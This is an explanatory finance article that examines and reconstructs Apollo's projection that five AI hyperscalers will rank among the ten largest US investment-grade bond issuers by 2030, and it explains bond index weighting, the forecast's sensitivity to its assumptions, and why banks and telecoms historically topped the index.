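# Apollo's forecast that AI hyperscalers will be half of the ten largest US investment-grade borrowers by 2030

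## The forecast and the market it is about

In January 2026 Apollo Global Management, an American asset manager, projected that five technology companies would all rank among the ten largest borrowers in the US market for highly rated corporate bonds by 2030. The five are Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and Alphabet, the parent of Google. Investors call them hyperscalers because they run data centres on a very large scale. They are borrowing to build more data centres for artificial intelligence (AI). When Apollo made the projection, only Oracle was in the top ten, at seventh. Seven banks and two telecoms companies, AT&T and Verizon, held the other nine places.

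The Financial Times reported the projection on or about 27 January 2026, and other outlets repeated it within days. NeoFeed (2026), a Brazilian business site, summarised the newspaper's account as saying that hyperscalers would make up half of the ten largest borrowers in the US corporate bond market by 2030, taking the lead from large banks and telecoms companies. City AM's *Big Tech’s AI borrowing boom tests US bond market* (2026) puts the share at "around half" and describes the technology companies as on track to become the dominant force in the market.

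Apollo's own forecast is conditional. *2026 Credit Outlook*, a white paper by Cortese, Bittencourt and their Apollo colleagues Akila Grewal, Shobhit Gupta and Tal Barak Harif (2026), projects that the five companies would reach the top ten if they paid for 20% of their AI investment with investment-grade bonds. "Dominant" overstates this, since JPMorgan and Bank of America still rank above all five technology companies in Apollo's table for 2030. John Cortese, who helps to run Apollo's corporate credit business, had published a looser version a few weeks earlier in *Credit Opportunities in 2026* (Cortese, 2025). He noted that Google had been only the 212th largest issuer in the index in early 2025 and could be in the top ten by 2030. Some reports credit the projection to Torsten Slok, Apollo's chief economist, because a short Apollo post, *How AI-Related Funding Will Reshape Credit Markets*,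 reprints the table, but the post refers readers to the *Credit Outlook*.

Apollo invests money for institutions such as insurers and pension funds, and lending is its largest asset management business. It sells private credit, meaning loans that companies place directly with investors outside the public bond market, so it has a commercial interest in how investors see that market.

### Bonds, ratings and spreads

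A corporate bond is a loan to a company, divided into pieces that investors can trade. Suppose a company sells $10 billion of ten-year bonds with 5% interest. The company, called the issuer, receives $10 billion now, pays the holders $500 million a year, and returns the $10 billion at the end of the tenth year. Holders who want their money sooner can sell their bonds to other investors at the market price. If, soon after the bonds are issued, investors want 6% a year from this company, they won't pay full price for a bond that pays 5%. The price would fall to about $93 for each $100 of debt. A buyer who paid that price and held the bond to the end would earn 6% a year, which is the bond's yield.

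Rating agencies, chiefly S&P, Moody's and Fitch, grade issuers and their bonds by how likely they think repayment is. S&P's scale starts at AAA and runs down through AA, A and BBB, with plus and minus signs for finer steps. Bonds rated BBB- or higher (Baa3 on Moody's scale) are investment grade, and anything lower is high yield, or "junk". The line matters because many insurers and pension funds have rules that limit their holdings of high-yield bonds. Most of the hyperscalers are rated between A and AA, according to IESE, the Spanish business school, so nearly all AI borrowing in the bond market has so far been investment grade.

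Investors usually quote the price of a company's credit as a spread, the extra yield on its bond over a US Treasury bond of similar maturity. Spreads are measured in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. If a ten-year Treasury yields 4.2% and a company's ten-year bond yields 5%, the spread is 80 basis points. The spread pays investors mainly for the risk that the company will not repay, and partly for the difficulty of selling a corporate bond quickly. Spreads were very low when Apollo wrote. Cortese and colleagues put the lowest point of 2025 at 72 basis points for investment-grade bonds as a whole and 260 for high yield. But an individual company's spread can move far from the average. Oracle's rose by more than 75 basis points after it sold $18 billion of bonds in the autumn of 2025, according to S&P Global figures reported by City AM.

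### How an index weights its issuers

The investment-grade market consists of thousands of bonds, and a bond index tracks them as a group. The index's publisher sets entry rules, lists every bond that meets them, and calculates the return on the whole list. Fund managers compare their own results with that return. Index funds hold the listed bonds, or a sample close to the full list, in the same proportions.

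Those proportions are based on market value. An issuer's index weight is the market value of its bonds in the index divided by the index's total market value. Apollo's forecast is about how issuers rank by weight.

Suppose an index has only two issuers, A and B, each with $100 billion of bonds trading at full price. Each has a weight of 50%, so an index fund with $3 billion holds $1.5 billion of each. Now A doubles its debt by selling another $100 billion of bonds. The index grows to $300 billion, A's weight rises to 200/300, or 66.7%, and B's falls to 33.3% although nothing about B has changed. To keep matching the index, the fund has to sell $500 million of B's bonds and buy $500 million of A's, whether or not its managers think A is the better borrower. A fall in A's price would undo little of this. If investors dislike the extra debt and A's bonds drop to 90% of their full price, A's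 weight is still 180/280, or 64.3%.

The real index is much less concentrated than that. In Apollo's table for December 2025, JPMorgan was the largest issuer with a weight of 1.9%, and Verizon was tenth with 0.9%. The weights of large companies are therefore so close that a small change can move a company up many places in the ranking.

### Three indices, and why their figures differ

Writers on hyperscaler debt use three indices: the Bloomberg US Corporate index, the ICE BofA US Corporate index and the JPMorgan US Liquid Index. All three track investment-grade corporate bonds in dollars, so they overlap heavily. Reuters' *DoubleLine Wary Of AI Funding Wave* put the whole US corporate bond market at $9 trillion in late 2025. Each index includes only the bonds that meet its rules, so one percentage point of weight represents at most about $90 billion of bonds. Verizon's 0.9% would then be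 roughly $80 billion, and Alphabet's 0.3% under $30 billion.

The indexes have slightly different entry rules. According to *ice_bofa*, a reference page from the data provider OpenBB, a bond in the ICE BofA index must have a fixed schedule of interest payments, at least $250 million outstanding, at least 18 months to maturity at issue, and at least one year remaining. The average of its Moody's, S&P and Fitch ratings must also be investment grade. Bloomberg's *Fixed Income Index Methodology* (2023) uses the middle of the three ratings instead. The two methods agree for most companies but can give different results near the investment-grade boundary. For example, suppose two agencies rate a bond BBB- and the third rates it BB-, three steps lower. The middle rating is BBB-, which is investment grade, but the average is BB+, which is junk.

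JPMorgan's index, as its name indicates, covers the more easily traded part of the market. For its related global corporate index, JPMorgan also sets a $250 million minimum for dollar bonds and moves bonds between investment grade and high yield at the end of the month after a rating change.

Apollo names Bloomberg and BofA as the data sources for its table but does not name the index. ICE BofA's index is perhaps more likely, since a chart in another Apollo post from the same month, *Hyperscalers Changing Their Capital Structure*, uses ICE BofA data. The choice should make little difference to the order of the largest issuers, because their bonds are large and highly rated enough to qualify for either index.

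Estimates of AI's share of the market depend heavily on which companies an analyst counts. JPMorgan calculated that AI and data-centre companies made up 14.5% of its US Liquid Index, and expected more than 20% by 2030. NeoFeed added that this share was already larger than that of the banks. Yet the weights of the five hyperscalers in Apollo's table for December 2025 add up to only about 3%. Index entry rules can't explain a gap that wide. JPMorgan was counting a broad class of businesses with a stake in AI, while Apollo was counting only five companies. Mistaking the 14.5% for the hyperscalers' share would therefore make it seem that they had already far exceeded Apollo's forecast when it was made. IESE reports a similar gap. It puts all debt with an AI label at about 15% of the investment-grade market, and estimates that the five hyperscalers alone could pass 5%.

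### Debt outstanding and yearly sales

"Largest borrower" can mean the company that owes the most or the company that sold the most new bonds in a given year. Apollo's forecast ranks companies by how much they owe on bonds in the index, but most of the striking numbers in news reports are for yearly sales. For example, the January coverage of the forecast also included Morgan Stanley's estimate that hyperscalers and related businesses would raise about $400 billion from investment-grade bonds in 2026, up from $170 billion in 2025 and $44 billion in 2024.

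The two measures are linked because a company's bonds outstanding at the end of a year equal those at the start, plus the bonds it sold, minus the bonds it repaid. A bank that sells $26 billion of bonds while $26 billion of its old ones fall due is one of the market's biggest sellers that year, but it owes the same amount as before. Index weight doesn't reflect all of a company's outstanding bonds, because a bond drops out of the index once it has less than a year to run, and a dollar index excludes bonds in euros or sterling.

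The *Credit Outlook* gives the two rankings separately. The table below puts them side by side for some of the companies, using weights as of December 2025 and Goldman Sachs's sales figures, which Cortese and colleagues reprint.

| Issuer | Rank by index weight | Index weight | Bonds sold in 2025 | Rank by 2025 sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan | 1 | 1.9% | $26.0bn | 5 |
| Oracle | 7 | 1.0% | $25.8bn | 7 |
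| AT&T | 8 | 1.0% | under $14bn | below 15 |
| Amazon | 15 | 0.7% | $15.0bn | 13 |
| Meta | 17 | 0.6% | $57.3bn | 1 |
| Microsoft | 42 | 0.4% | under $14bn | below 15 |
| Alphabet | 67 | 0.3% | $22.5bn | 10 |

Meta was the largest seller of debt in 2025 but only the 17th largest issuer by weight. This is partly because Goldman's sales figure includes $27.3 billion that a separate company, Beignet Investor, raised for a data centre with Meta's backing. Without it, Meta sold $30 billion and would come third. The main reason is that Meta started borrowing late. It had no long-term debt until 2022, as the Financial Times' *It's not just SpaceX* points out. AT&T, by contrast, appears in none of the lists of the 15 largest sellers from 2021 to 2025 but still ranks eighth by weight because of debt it had built up earlier.

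Yearly rankings by bond sales also change a lot. Pfizer sold more bonds than any other company in 2023, $31 billion, but was not in the top 15 in any of the other four years. Rankings by weight change more slowly, so a forecast that five particular companies will all be in the top ten by weight is a stronger claim than a forecast that they will sell a lot of bonds in one year.

The two measures can differ widely, as they do for big technology companies' euro bonds. In August 2026, the ECB (2026) calculated that US big tech accounted for slightly over 1% of benchmark euro corporate bond indices, with around €40 billion outstanding, but almost 10% of new euro bond sales by non-financial companies.

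Jason Greenblath, a portfolio manager at American Century Investments, told Quartz (2026) that a company selling $25 billion or $50 billion of debt at a time can very easily become one of the ten largest borrowers. This is clearly true for yearly debt sales, since Alphabet ranked tenth in 2025 with $22.5 billion. Reaching the top ten by debt outstanding takes longer. On the rough scale above, $25 billion adds about 0.3 percentage points of weight, enough to lift a company from Alphabet's position at the end of 2025 to about Meta's. Alphabet would have needed two or three sales of that size, or one of $50 billion, to come near Verizon in tenth place, and more if the companies above it kept borrowing.

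The hyperscalers may well sell bonds at that pace for years. In a note of 9 January 2026, BofA Securities expected the five to borrow roughly $140 billion a year over the next three years, and possibly more than $300 billion (reported in Tiger Brokers' *AI hyperscalers will drive higher US corporate bond supply in 2026*, 2026). Together, the five averaged $28 billion a year between 2020 and 2024. BofA expected the six largest US banks to sell $157 billion a year, so the average hyperscaler would sell $28 billion a year, slightly more than the average bank's $26 billion. But the same volume of sales would add more to what Meta and Alphabet owe, because they have few old bonds to replace, while the banks have been large issuers for a long time and have many. Like Apollo, BofA's analysts concluded that the five could become some of the largest issuers in the index, but they gave no ranks or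 date.

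## How Apollo arrived at five companies in the top ten

Cortese and colleagues present the projection as one table with two rankings of the issuers in the investment-grade index. The first is by weight in December 2025, and the second is by weight after four years of heavy hyperscaler borrowing. A note under the table contains the whole method. Apollo assumes that the hyperscalers sell investment-grade bonds to pay for 20% of their capital expenditure (capex) from 2026 to 2029, while the rest of the index grows by 5% a year. The capex figures come from the Bloomberg consensus, which combines the forecasts of the analysts who follow each company.

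The table is headed "AI capex", but Apollo applies the 20% to consensus capex without separating out AI. Amazon's figure therefore includes warehouses as well as data centres.

The table below gives Apollo's two rankings. The last column is a reconstruction, which the next part explains.

| Issuer | Rank, Dec 2025 | Weight, Dec 2025 | Rank after borrowing | Weight after borrowing | Reconstructed weight |
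|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan | 1 | 1.9% | 1 | 1.8% | 1.83% |
| Bank of America | 2 | 1.7% | 2 | 1.6% | 1.63% |
| Amazon | 15 | 0.7% | 3 | 1.6% | 1.63% |
| Morgan Stanley | 3 | 1.6% | 4 | 1.5% | 1.54% |
| Meta | 17 | 0.6% | 5 | 1.4% | 1.38% |
| Microsoft | 42 | 0.4% | 6 | 1.4% | 1.40% |
| Oracle | 7 | 1.0% | 7 | 1.2% | 1.22% |
| Alphabet | 67 | 0.3% | 8 | 1.2% | 1.18% |
| Citigroup | 4 | 1.2% | 9 | 1.2% | 1.15% |
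| Wells Fargo | 5 | 1.2% | 10 | 1.2% | 1.15% |
| Goldman Sachs | 6 | 1.2% | 11 | 1.1% | 1.15% |
| AT&T | 8 | 1.0% | 12 | 0.9% | 0.96% |
| HSBC | 9 | 0.9% | 13 | 0.9% | 0.86% |
| Verizon | 10 | 0.9% | 14 | 0.8% | 0.86% |
| Comcast | 11 | 0.8% | 15 | 0.8% | 0.77% |

Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet enter the top ten, joining Oracle, which stays seventh. Goldman Sachs, AT&T, HSBC and Verizon fall to between 11th and 14th. That leaves no telecoms companies in the top ten, but five US banks remain, with JPMorgan and Bank of America still first and second. The hyperscalers' combined weight rises from 3.0% to 6.8%, though Slok (2026) has since estimated in *How Diversified Is Your Portfolio, Really?* that it could approach 10% by 2030.

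The lowest places in the new top ten are very close. Oracle, Alphabet, Citigroup and Wells Fargo each have a weight of 1.2%, and Goldman Sachs misses the list with 1.1%.

### Rebuilding the table

Apollo did not publish its workings, but the rule is simple enough to write as a formula. Let B be the value of an issuer's bonds in the index at the start, C a hyperscaler's capex over the four years, f the funding share and g the yearly growth of the rest of the index. Then:

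New weight of a hyperscaler = (B + f × C) ÷ N

New weight of any other issuer = B × (1 + g)^4 ÷ N

N, the value of the whole index at the end, equals R × (1 + g)^4 + H + f × T. H is the starting value of the five hyperscalers' bonds, R is the starting value of everyone else's bonds, and T is the five companies' combined capex.

The capex figures come from a chart elsewhere in the *Credit Outlook*. In billions of dollars:

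| Company | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | Total | 20% of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 147 | 167 | 160 | 172 | 646 | 129.2 |
| Microsoft | 153 | 167 | 172 | 159 | 651 | 130.2 |
| Alphabet | 127 | 137 | 149 | 153 | 566 | 113.2 |
| Meta | 112 | 127 | 139 | 167 | 545 | 109.0 |
| Oracle | 42 | 62 | 77 | 79 | 260 | 52.0 |
| All five | 581 | 660 | 697 | 730 | 2,668 | 533.6 |

Suppose the index was worth $9.5 trillion in December 2025. The five hyperscalers' 3.0% share would be $285 billion, and other borrowers' bonds would be worth $9.215 trillion. If those other bonds grow 5% a year for four years, a factor of 1.2155, they reach about $11.2 trillion. Adding the hyperscalers' existing $285 billion and their $534 billion of new bonds brings the index to about $12.02 trillion.

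Amazon starts with 0.7% of $9.5 trillion, or $66.5 billion. It adds 20% of $646 billion, or $129.2 billion, and ends with $195.7 billion. That is 1.63% of $12.02 trillion, and Apollo's table lists 1.6%.

Alphabet starts with 0.3%, or $28.5 billion, and adds $113.2 billion. It ends with $141.7 billion, or 1.18%, which matches Apollo's 1.2%. About four fifths of Alphabet's final debt is therefore borrowing that Apollo assumed would happen.

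The banks' weights in the index fall even though they owe more. JPMorgan's bonds grow from $180.5 billion to $219.4 billion, but the index grows slightly faster, so JPMorgan's weight falls from 1.9% to 1.83%.

Rounded to one decimal place, the reconstruction agrees with Apollo's table for 12 of the 15 issuers. Goldman Sachs, AT&T and Verizon are 0.1 percentage points too high, which rounding in the starting weights can explain. For example, if Goldman's unrounded starting weight was 1.17%, it would appear as 1.2% in the first ranking and 1.1% in the second.

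The $9.5 trillion is an inference, because Cortese and colleagues do not give the size of the index. Allowing for rounding, any size from about $9 trillion to a little over $10 trillion fits. Published estimates make this range plausible but do not settle the exact size. Federated Hermes, an American fund manager, put the investment-grade credit index it follows at nearly $8.5 trillion. *US Corporate Bonds Statistics*, from the trade association SIFMA, puts US corporate bonds at $12.1 trillion in mid-2026, but this includes junk bonds. Apollo may also have assumed that the rest of the index would grow for five years, to the end of 2030. A starting size of about $9 trillion would then fit best, and the results below would barely change.

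It is also somewhat uncertain which segment of the capex chart belongs to which company. Each year's bar is a stack of five segments, and the figures above assume that they follow the order of the legend: Amazon, Meta, Oracle, Alphabet, Microsoft. If the order were reversed, Amazon and Microsoft would swap figures, and so would Meta and Alphabet. Analysts expected Amazon to spend $146 billion in 2026, according to CoStar News (2026), which suggests the legend's order is right because it is closer to the $147 billion segment than to the $153 billion one. The consensus for Alphabet of $119.5 billion in Bloomberg's *Alphabet Plans Record Spending in Race to Win AI Customers* (2026) fits both orders equally well, since it lies halfway between the two candidates. A wrong reading would change no company's new debt by more than about $4 billion.

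The chart also shows that Apollo's headline spending figure is slightly off. Cortese and colleagues write of more than $2.7 trillion from 2025 to 2029, but the bars for 2026 to 2029 alone add up to $2.67 trillion, so the total seems to leave out 2025.

### How much depends on 20%

Every issuer's weight has the same denominator, N, so an issuer's rank depends only on how many dollars of bonds it has at the end compared with the issuers ranked near it. For Alphabet, the comparison that matters is with Goldman Sachs, the first company outside the top ten.

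After four years of 5% growth, Goldman would have $133 billion to $138 billion of bonds in the index, based on the range of starting weights that fit Apollo's table. Alphabet would have $28.5 billion plus the funding share times $566 billion, which matches Goldman's total at a funding share between 18.4% and 19.4%. Alphabet's starting weight is rounded too, which widens the range to roughly 18% to 20%. At a funding share below that range, Alphabet drops to 11th, leaving four hyperscalers in the top ten.

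So Apollo's 20% is close to the lowest funding share that produces the headline. It is also not far below the share that would produce a much more dramatic one. Amazon is practically level with Bank of America at 20%, and at about 24% it would pass JPMorgan to become the largest issuer in the index. The formula gives these results for other shares:

| Funding share | New hyperscaler bonds, 2026–2029 | Hyperscalers in the top ten | Amazon's rank |
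|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $267bn | 3 | 7 |
| 15% | $400bn | 4 | 4 |
| 20% | $534bn | 5 | 3 |
| 25% | $667bn | 5 | 1 |
| 50% | $1,334bn | 5 | 1 |

The OECD's *Corporate debt market outlook in a transforming world* (2026) also considers a 50% case, in which nine large technology companies pay for half of their capex with bonds. It puts the nine companies' capex at $4.1 trillion from 2026 to 2030. If Apollo's five companies paid for the same share of their capex with bonds, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet would take the first four places, and Oracle would be about level with JPMorgan.

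The 20% figure looks cautious in total. It amounts to an average of $133 billion a year, close to the $140 billion that BofA expected in January 2026. For 2026 alone it comes to $116 billion, less than the $121 billion of debt the five companies sold in 2025, although Fortune (2025) reported that $27 billion of the 2025 total was for Meta's data centre in Louisiana.

Other projections are much larger, but they cover more. According to Mellon's *Global Macro Views*, Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan think the technology sector may need to issue up to $1.5 trillion of debt over the next few years. Cortese wrote in December 2025 that debt markets could finance $300 billion to $400 billion a year, and put the five companies' announced capex at more than $1.5 trillion over five years. Borrowing $300 billion a year for five years would cover about all of that capex, so his estimate probably allows for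 further increases in capex or for borrowing by other companies.

The 5% growth rate matters about as much as the funding share. If Goldman's bonds didn't grow, Alphabet would need to fund only about 15% of its capex with bonds to stay ahead. It would need 17% at 3% growth, 19% at 5%, and 21% at 7%, the last of which is more than Apollo assumed. With the funding share fixed at 20%, Alphabet loses its place once Goldman's bonds grow by more than about 6% a year.

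Past growth partly supports Apollo's 5% assumption. Federated Hermes found that its credit index had grown by over 50% since 2015, or a little more than 4% a year, and SIFMA's total grew by 4.2% in the year to mid-2026. But forecasts for 2026 were much higher. Apollo's rule implies that the index grows by about $577 billion in the first year, with $461 billion from 5% growth in the rest of the index and $116 billion from the hyperscalers. The same white paper reprints a Morgan Stanley forecast of $1 trillion of net investment-grade supply in 2026 (new bonds minus those repaid). Barclays expected $945 billion of net corporate issuance, according to Quartz. If Morgan Stanley was right and the hyperscalers borrowed only what Apollo assumed, the rest of the index would grow by more than 9% that year.

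This would weaken the forecast only if the banks did the extra borrowing. Bonds from utilities or from companies paying for mergers would enlarge the index and reduce everyone else's weight, but they would not move Goldman past Alphabet. Apollo's rule doesn't make this distinction, because it assumes that all issuers outside the five grow at the same 5%. It also rules out newcomers, yet Cortese and colleagues expect a wave of very large mergers, and a company that borrowed enough for one could enter the top ten.

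Planned capex, the third input, has risen, which supports the forecast. Alphabet needs about $107 billion of new index debt over the four years to match Goldman, or $27 billion a year. In February 2026 it told investors that it would spend up to $185 billion that year, and $27 billion is only about 14% of that. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Amazon had raised its 2026 capex plan to $220 billion. Apollo's chart shows $147 billion.

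### The same share for every company

Apollo gave all five companies the same 20% funding share, although they had been borrowing very differently. Another chart in the *Credit Outlook* compares each company's recent bond offering with its expected capex over the following twelve months. The offering came to 11% of capex for Amazon, 21% for Alphabet, 29% for Meta and 47% for Oracle. Microsoft had none. (Cortese and colleagues put Oracle nearer 40% in the text, where they use the company's own capex guidance of $50 billion.) The plain average of the five, counting Microsoft as zero, is about 22%. This may be where the 20% comes from, but Apollo doesn't explain the choice.

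If each company kept to its own share for four years, total borrowing would be $470 billion, not much less than Apollo's $534 billion, but the ranking would be different. Oracle and Meta would each have more than $215 billion of bonds in the index, almost as much as JPMorgan. Alphabet would be about sixth. Amazon would have $138 billion, roughly level with Citigroup, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs, and would keep a place between seventh and tenth. Microsoft would still have $38 billion, or 0.3% of the index, and would be far outside the top ten.

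These shares are a weak guide to the next four years, since each compares recent borrowing with a year's spending, and a company could easily sell more bonds before the year ended. Still, they show that Microsoft is the least certain of the five. In November 2025, BofA's credit strategists noted that it was the only hyperscaler that had not raised money in the bond market, The DESK's *BofA* reported. TwentyFour Asset Management's *How hyperscaler issuance is reshaping the Treasury curve* still describes it in 2026 as the only one yet to raise long-term debt for its 2026 and 2027 capex. If the other four followed Apollo's rule, Microsoft would have to fund about 15% of its capex with bonds to pass Goldman. That is about $97 billion over four years, compared with about $38 billion of Microsoft bonds in the index at the start.

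Microsoft didn't need the money either when Apollo wrote. BofA's strategists thought that Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft could pay for their capex out of operating cash flow, while Meta and especially Oracle would have to return to the market. In a later note, which Fortune (2025) reported in December, BofA held that the whole group could cover near-term capex with cash and was borrowing for flexibility and a better cost of capital. For at least three of the five, then, management decides the funding share, and analysts can't derive it from a gap between income and spending. A single number for all five is therefore hard to defend as a prediction, though it is a reasonable way to illustrate scale.

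### What the rule leaves out

The rule adds the 20% to what the companies already owe, as if none of their bonds ever fell due. But repayments are large. Morgan Stanley forecast $2.25 trillion of gross investment-grade sales in 2026 but only $1 trillion of net supply, because it expected borrowers to retire $1.25 trillion. The OECD calculates that 24% of the investment-grade debt of non-financial companies worldwide falls due within three years. At that rate, Alphabet would lose almost $7 billion of its $28.5 billion of index debt. Unless it borrowed that much again on top of the 20%, it would end up about level with Goldman.

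Currency has a larger effect, because bonds in euros or sterling help pay for data centres but don't count in a dollar index. BofA expected about a quarter of hyperscaler issuance in 2026 to be in foreign currencies, according to RTTNews. If a company funded 20% of its capex with bonds and a quarter of those were in other currencies, only bonds worth 15% of capex would count towards its weight. With all five companies at 15%, Alphabet misses the top ten. Alphabet would have to fund about 25% of its capex with bonds to match Apollo's result with that mix of currencies.

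Alphabet's bond sale of November 2025, for example, raised the equivalent of $25 billion in two currencies, according to IFR's *North America Investment-Grade Corporate Bond House*. Quartz puts the dollar part at $17.5 billion. Apollo's figure of 21% of capex is correct only if it includes both currencies, because the dollar bonds alone come to about 15% of the capex that analysts then expected. Alphabet has kept borrowing abroad, and the ECB found that Alphabet and Amazon were the largest non-financial issuers of euro bonds in 2026.

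Some debt doesn't appear under a hyperscaler's name. Beignet Investor, for example, borrowed for Meta's Louisiana data centre, and Meta supports that debt through long-term lease commitments. Cortese and colleagues add that Oracle relies almost entirely on leased data centres, which other parties finance project by project. They stress that figures for hyperscaler bond sales therefore understate AI borrowing. This also counts against their own table, because money a company raises this way doesn't add to its index weight.

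Finally, the rule ignores changes in bond prices, which might not affect all issuers equally. TwentyFour Asset Management, a bond fund manager, found that 41% of hyperscalers' 2025 and 2026 issuance had maturities beyond 15 years, compared with 16% for the ICE BofA index. Longer bonds have a higher duration, which is roughly the percentage by which a bond's price falls when its yield rises by one percentage point. If Alphabet's bonds had an average duration of 10 and Goldman's had one of 6, a one-point rise in yields would cut Alphabet's $141.7 billion to about $127.5 billion and Goldman's $135 billion to about $127 billion. Almost all of Alphabet's lead would disappear without either company borrowing or repaying anything. A fall in yields would widen the lead.

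Most of these omissions make it harder for the companies to reach Apollo's forecast ranks at a 20% funding share, but higher capex makes it easier. The increase in capex since January has been large for Alphabet and Amazon.

### From a condition to a forecast

Cortese and colleagues describe the table in the conditional. Funding 20% of capex in the investment-grade market "would propel" Amazon to third place, and the other four "would all move into the top 10". They don't say how likely the 20% is. Apollo kept both assumptions in the note when it reissued the table in a chart file dated 30 January 2026, a few days after the first press reports.

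The press reports in City AM and NeoFeed mention neither the 20% nor the 5%, so a reader could not tell that the result would change if the companies borrowed slightly less.

Apollo is partly responsible for the confusion. Just before the table, Cortese and colleagues state unconditionally that the hyperscalers "will grow to become among the largest issuers" in the market. In its short post, Apollo likewise expects AI borrowing to reorder the top ranks, and refers to "just 20%" of capex, as if more were likely. So Apollo did make a forecast, but without specific ranks or a date. The ranks come from the conditional calculation, but the newspapers reported them as an unconditional forecast.

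Quartz repeated the 20% condition in May 2026 but then described the projection as "already playing out". Its first evidence was that Alphabet's long-term debt had more than quadrupled in 2025, to $46.5 billion. That growth came before the four years the projection covers, and the starting weights already included some of it.

The same point explains why Google is 67th in the table when Cortese had placed it 212th. His figure was for early 2025, and the table starts in December. Alphabet climbed those 145 places in less than a year, while selling $22.5 billion of bonds. Under Apollo's rule, Alphabet adds $113 billion, five times as much, to climb the remaining 59 places to eighth.

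## Why banks and telecoms held the top places

Large banks reached the top of the index by borrowing every year, which they do partly because US rules make them keep a minimum amount of long-term debt. AT&T and Verizon got there by borrowing in bursts to buy other companies and radio spectrum, and they still carry much of that debt. Apollo applies a single 5% growth rate to both groups despite this difference.

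### Why large banks need bonds

Banks fund their loans and investments mostly with other people's money. Much of it is deposits, which customers can withdraw at short notice, so banks also sell bonds to secure funding for years. Bonds are only a small part of their funding, but the largest banks are so big that this is still a lot of bonds. Regulators list eight US banks whose failure could damage the whole financial system. These banks had $15.5 trillion of assets in 2024, according to the US deposit insurer, the FDIC (2025), and the rules then required them to have at least $809 billion of long-term debt, or about 5% of their assets. Six of them, JPMorgan, Bank of America, Morgan Stanley, Citigroup, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs, together made up 8.8% of the index in Apollo's table for December 2025.

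The Federal Reserve's *Total Loss-Absorbing Capacity, Long-Term Debt, and Clean Holding Company Requirements* (2017) set the debt requirement, which banks have had to meet since January 2019. The requirement is meant to let a large bank fail without a taxpayer rescue. A bank's capital, mainly its shareholders' equity, absorbs losses first, but most of it has usually gone by the time the bank fails. Bondholders take the next losses. A court or regulator reduces what the bank owes them so that its assets exceed its debts again, and that excess is the bank's new capital. The Federal Reserve calls this a "capital refill".

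Debt meets the requirement only if the banking group's parent company issues it directly, without collateral and on simple terms. The parent also may not take deposits or borrow short-term from outsiders. This helps explain why banks rank so high, because all the required bonds are in one company's name and count towards one issuer's weight, unlike the Beignet debt that Meta supports.

### The rule applied to an average bank

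The Federal Reserve's totals for the eight banks are enough to work out approximate figures for an average one in 2024. It had about $2,250 billion of leverage exposure, which is a bank's assets plus some commitments that are not on its balance sheet, whatever their risk. It had about $915 billion of risk-weighted assets, a smaller total because safe assets count for less and most Treasury bonds count for nothing. Its surcharge, an extra capital requirement that rises with the harm its failure could do, was about 3.2% of risk-weighted assets. The calculation was then:

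1. Take 6% plus the surcharge, or 9.2%, of risk-weighted assets. That is $84 billion.
2. Take 4.5% of leverage exposure. That is $101 billion.
3. The bank needs the larger amount in long-term debt, so it needs $101 billion.
4. It also has to meet a requirement for long-term debt and capital combined, which averaged about $222 billion. Above the $101 billion of debt, it can use either bonds or capital.

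If losses wipe out all of this bank's capital, the parent company enters bankruptcy while its subsidiaries keep operating. Cancelling the $101 billion of bonds then creates the same amount of new capital. If the bank's exposure has shrunk by a tenth in the crisis, to $2,025 billion, the new capital is 5% of that exposure, the level the leverage rule required of a healthy bank when the Federal Reserve chose the 4.5%.

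The bank has to keep selling bonds because a bond counts at only half its value when it has between one and two years left, and not at all in its last year. If the bank sold only ten-year bonds, in equal amounts each year, it would have to sell about $12 billion a year to keep the counted total at $101 billion. With only five-year bonds, it would have to sell about $29 billion a year. BofA's forecast of $26 billion a year for the average large US bank is within that range. Regulators agreed on a similar international standard in 2015, which helps explain why HSBC, a British bank, is also in the top ten.

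### How AT&T and Verizon built up their debt

AT&T and Verizon were long the largest non-financial issuers because they made several very large purchases and financed much of the cost with bonds.

Verizon's biggest acquisition was the 45% of Verizon Wireless that belonged to Vodafone, a British phone company. It agreed to pay $130 billion for the stake in 2013 and sold $49 billion of bonds that September, a record at the time. AT&T bought television and film companies. It paid $48.5 billion for DirecTV in 2015 and $85 billion for Time Warner in 2018, and took on the debts of both. It sold $17.5 billion of bonds in one offering before the DirecTV deal closed and $22.5 billion before the Time Warner deal closed.

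Spectrum is the other large cost. A mobile network needs exclusive rights to radio frequencies, which the US government auctions, and the winners must pay within months. In the 2021 auction of frequencies for 5G, Verizon bid $45.5 billion and AT&T $23.4 billion. Verizon sold $25 billion of bonds that March, nearly all of the $26 billion that Cortese and colleagues list for it that year. Both companies also spend roughly $20 billion a year on their networks. Their customers pay every month, so lenders have let them refinance old bonds rather than pay them off.

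AT&T reversed its largest acquisition in 2022, when it combined the former Time Warner with Discovery, another media company, and received about $40 billion in cash. The new company, Warner Bros. Discovery, sold $30 billion of bonds that year, so much of the debt stayed in the market with a different borrower.

A single deal could also raise AT&T's debt above what Apollo assumes. In August 2025 AT&T agreed to buy spectrum from EchoStar, a satellite company, for about $23 billion. Assuming an index of $9.5 trillion, which fits Apollo's table, AT&T started with about $95 billion of bonds in the index, and growth of 5% a year would add only $20 billion over four years. If AT&T also paid for the spectrum entirely with bonds, it would end with about $138 billion, level with Citigroup and Wells Fargo, which have the last two places in Apollo's projected top ten.

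Telecoms debt can also make the technology companies' share look larger than it is. Apollo's chart of how the index is changing counts telecoms and cable companies as "tech", so the rising share it shows includes this older debt.

### The largest sellers of bonds, 2021 to 2025

Cortese and colleagues list the 15 largest sellers of bonds in each year from 2021 to 2025. The table below adds up their figures. It does not count American Express, which was on the 2022 list, as a bank.

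| Year | Sales by the top 15 | Banks in the top 15 | Sales by those banks | Banks' share | Sales by hyperscalers in the top 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $349bn | 8 | $222bn | 64% | $34bn |
| 2022 | $327bn | 11 | $247bn | 76% | $21bn |
| 2023 | $267bn | 10 | $179bn | 67% | none |
| 2024 | $292bn | 8 | $196bn | 67% | none |
| 2025 | $382bn | 9 | $222bn | 58% | $121bn |

Until 2025 the banks were on the list year after year, while most other companies came and went. Amgen and Pfizer appeared only in 2023, and Mars only in 2025, when each was paying for a takeover. Hyperscalers may stay on the list as the banks did, because they are borrowing for spending that recurs every year.

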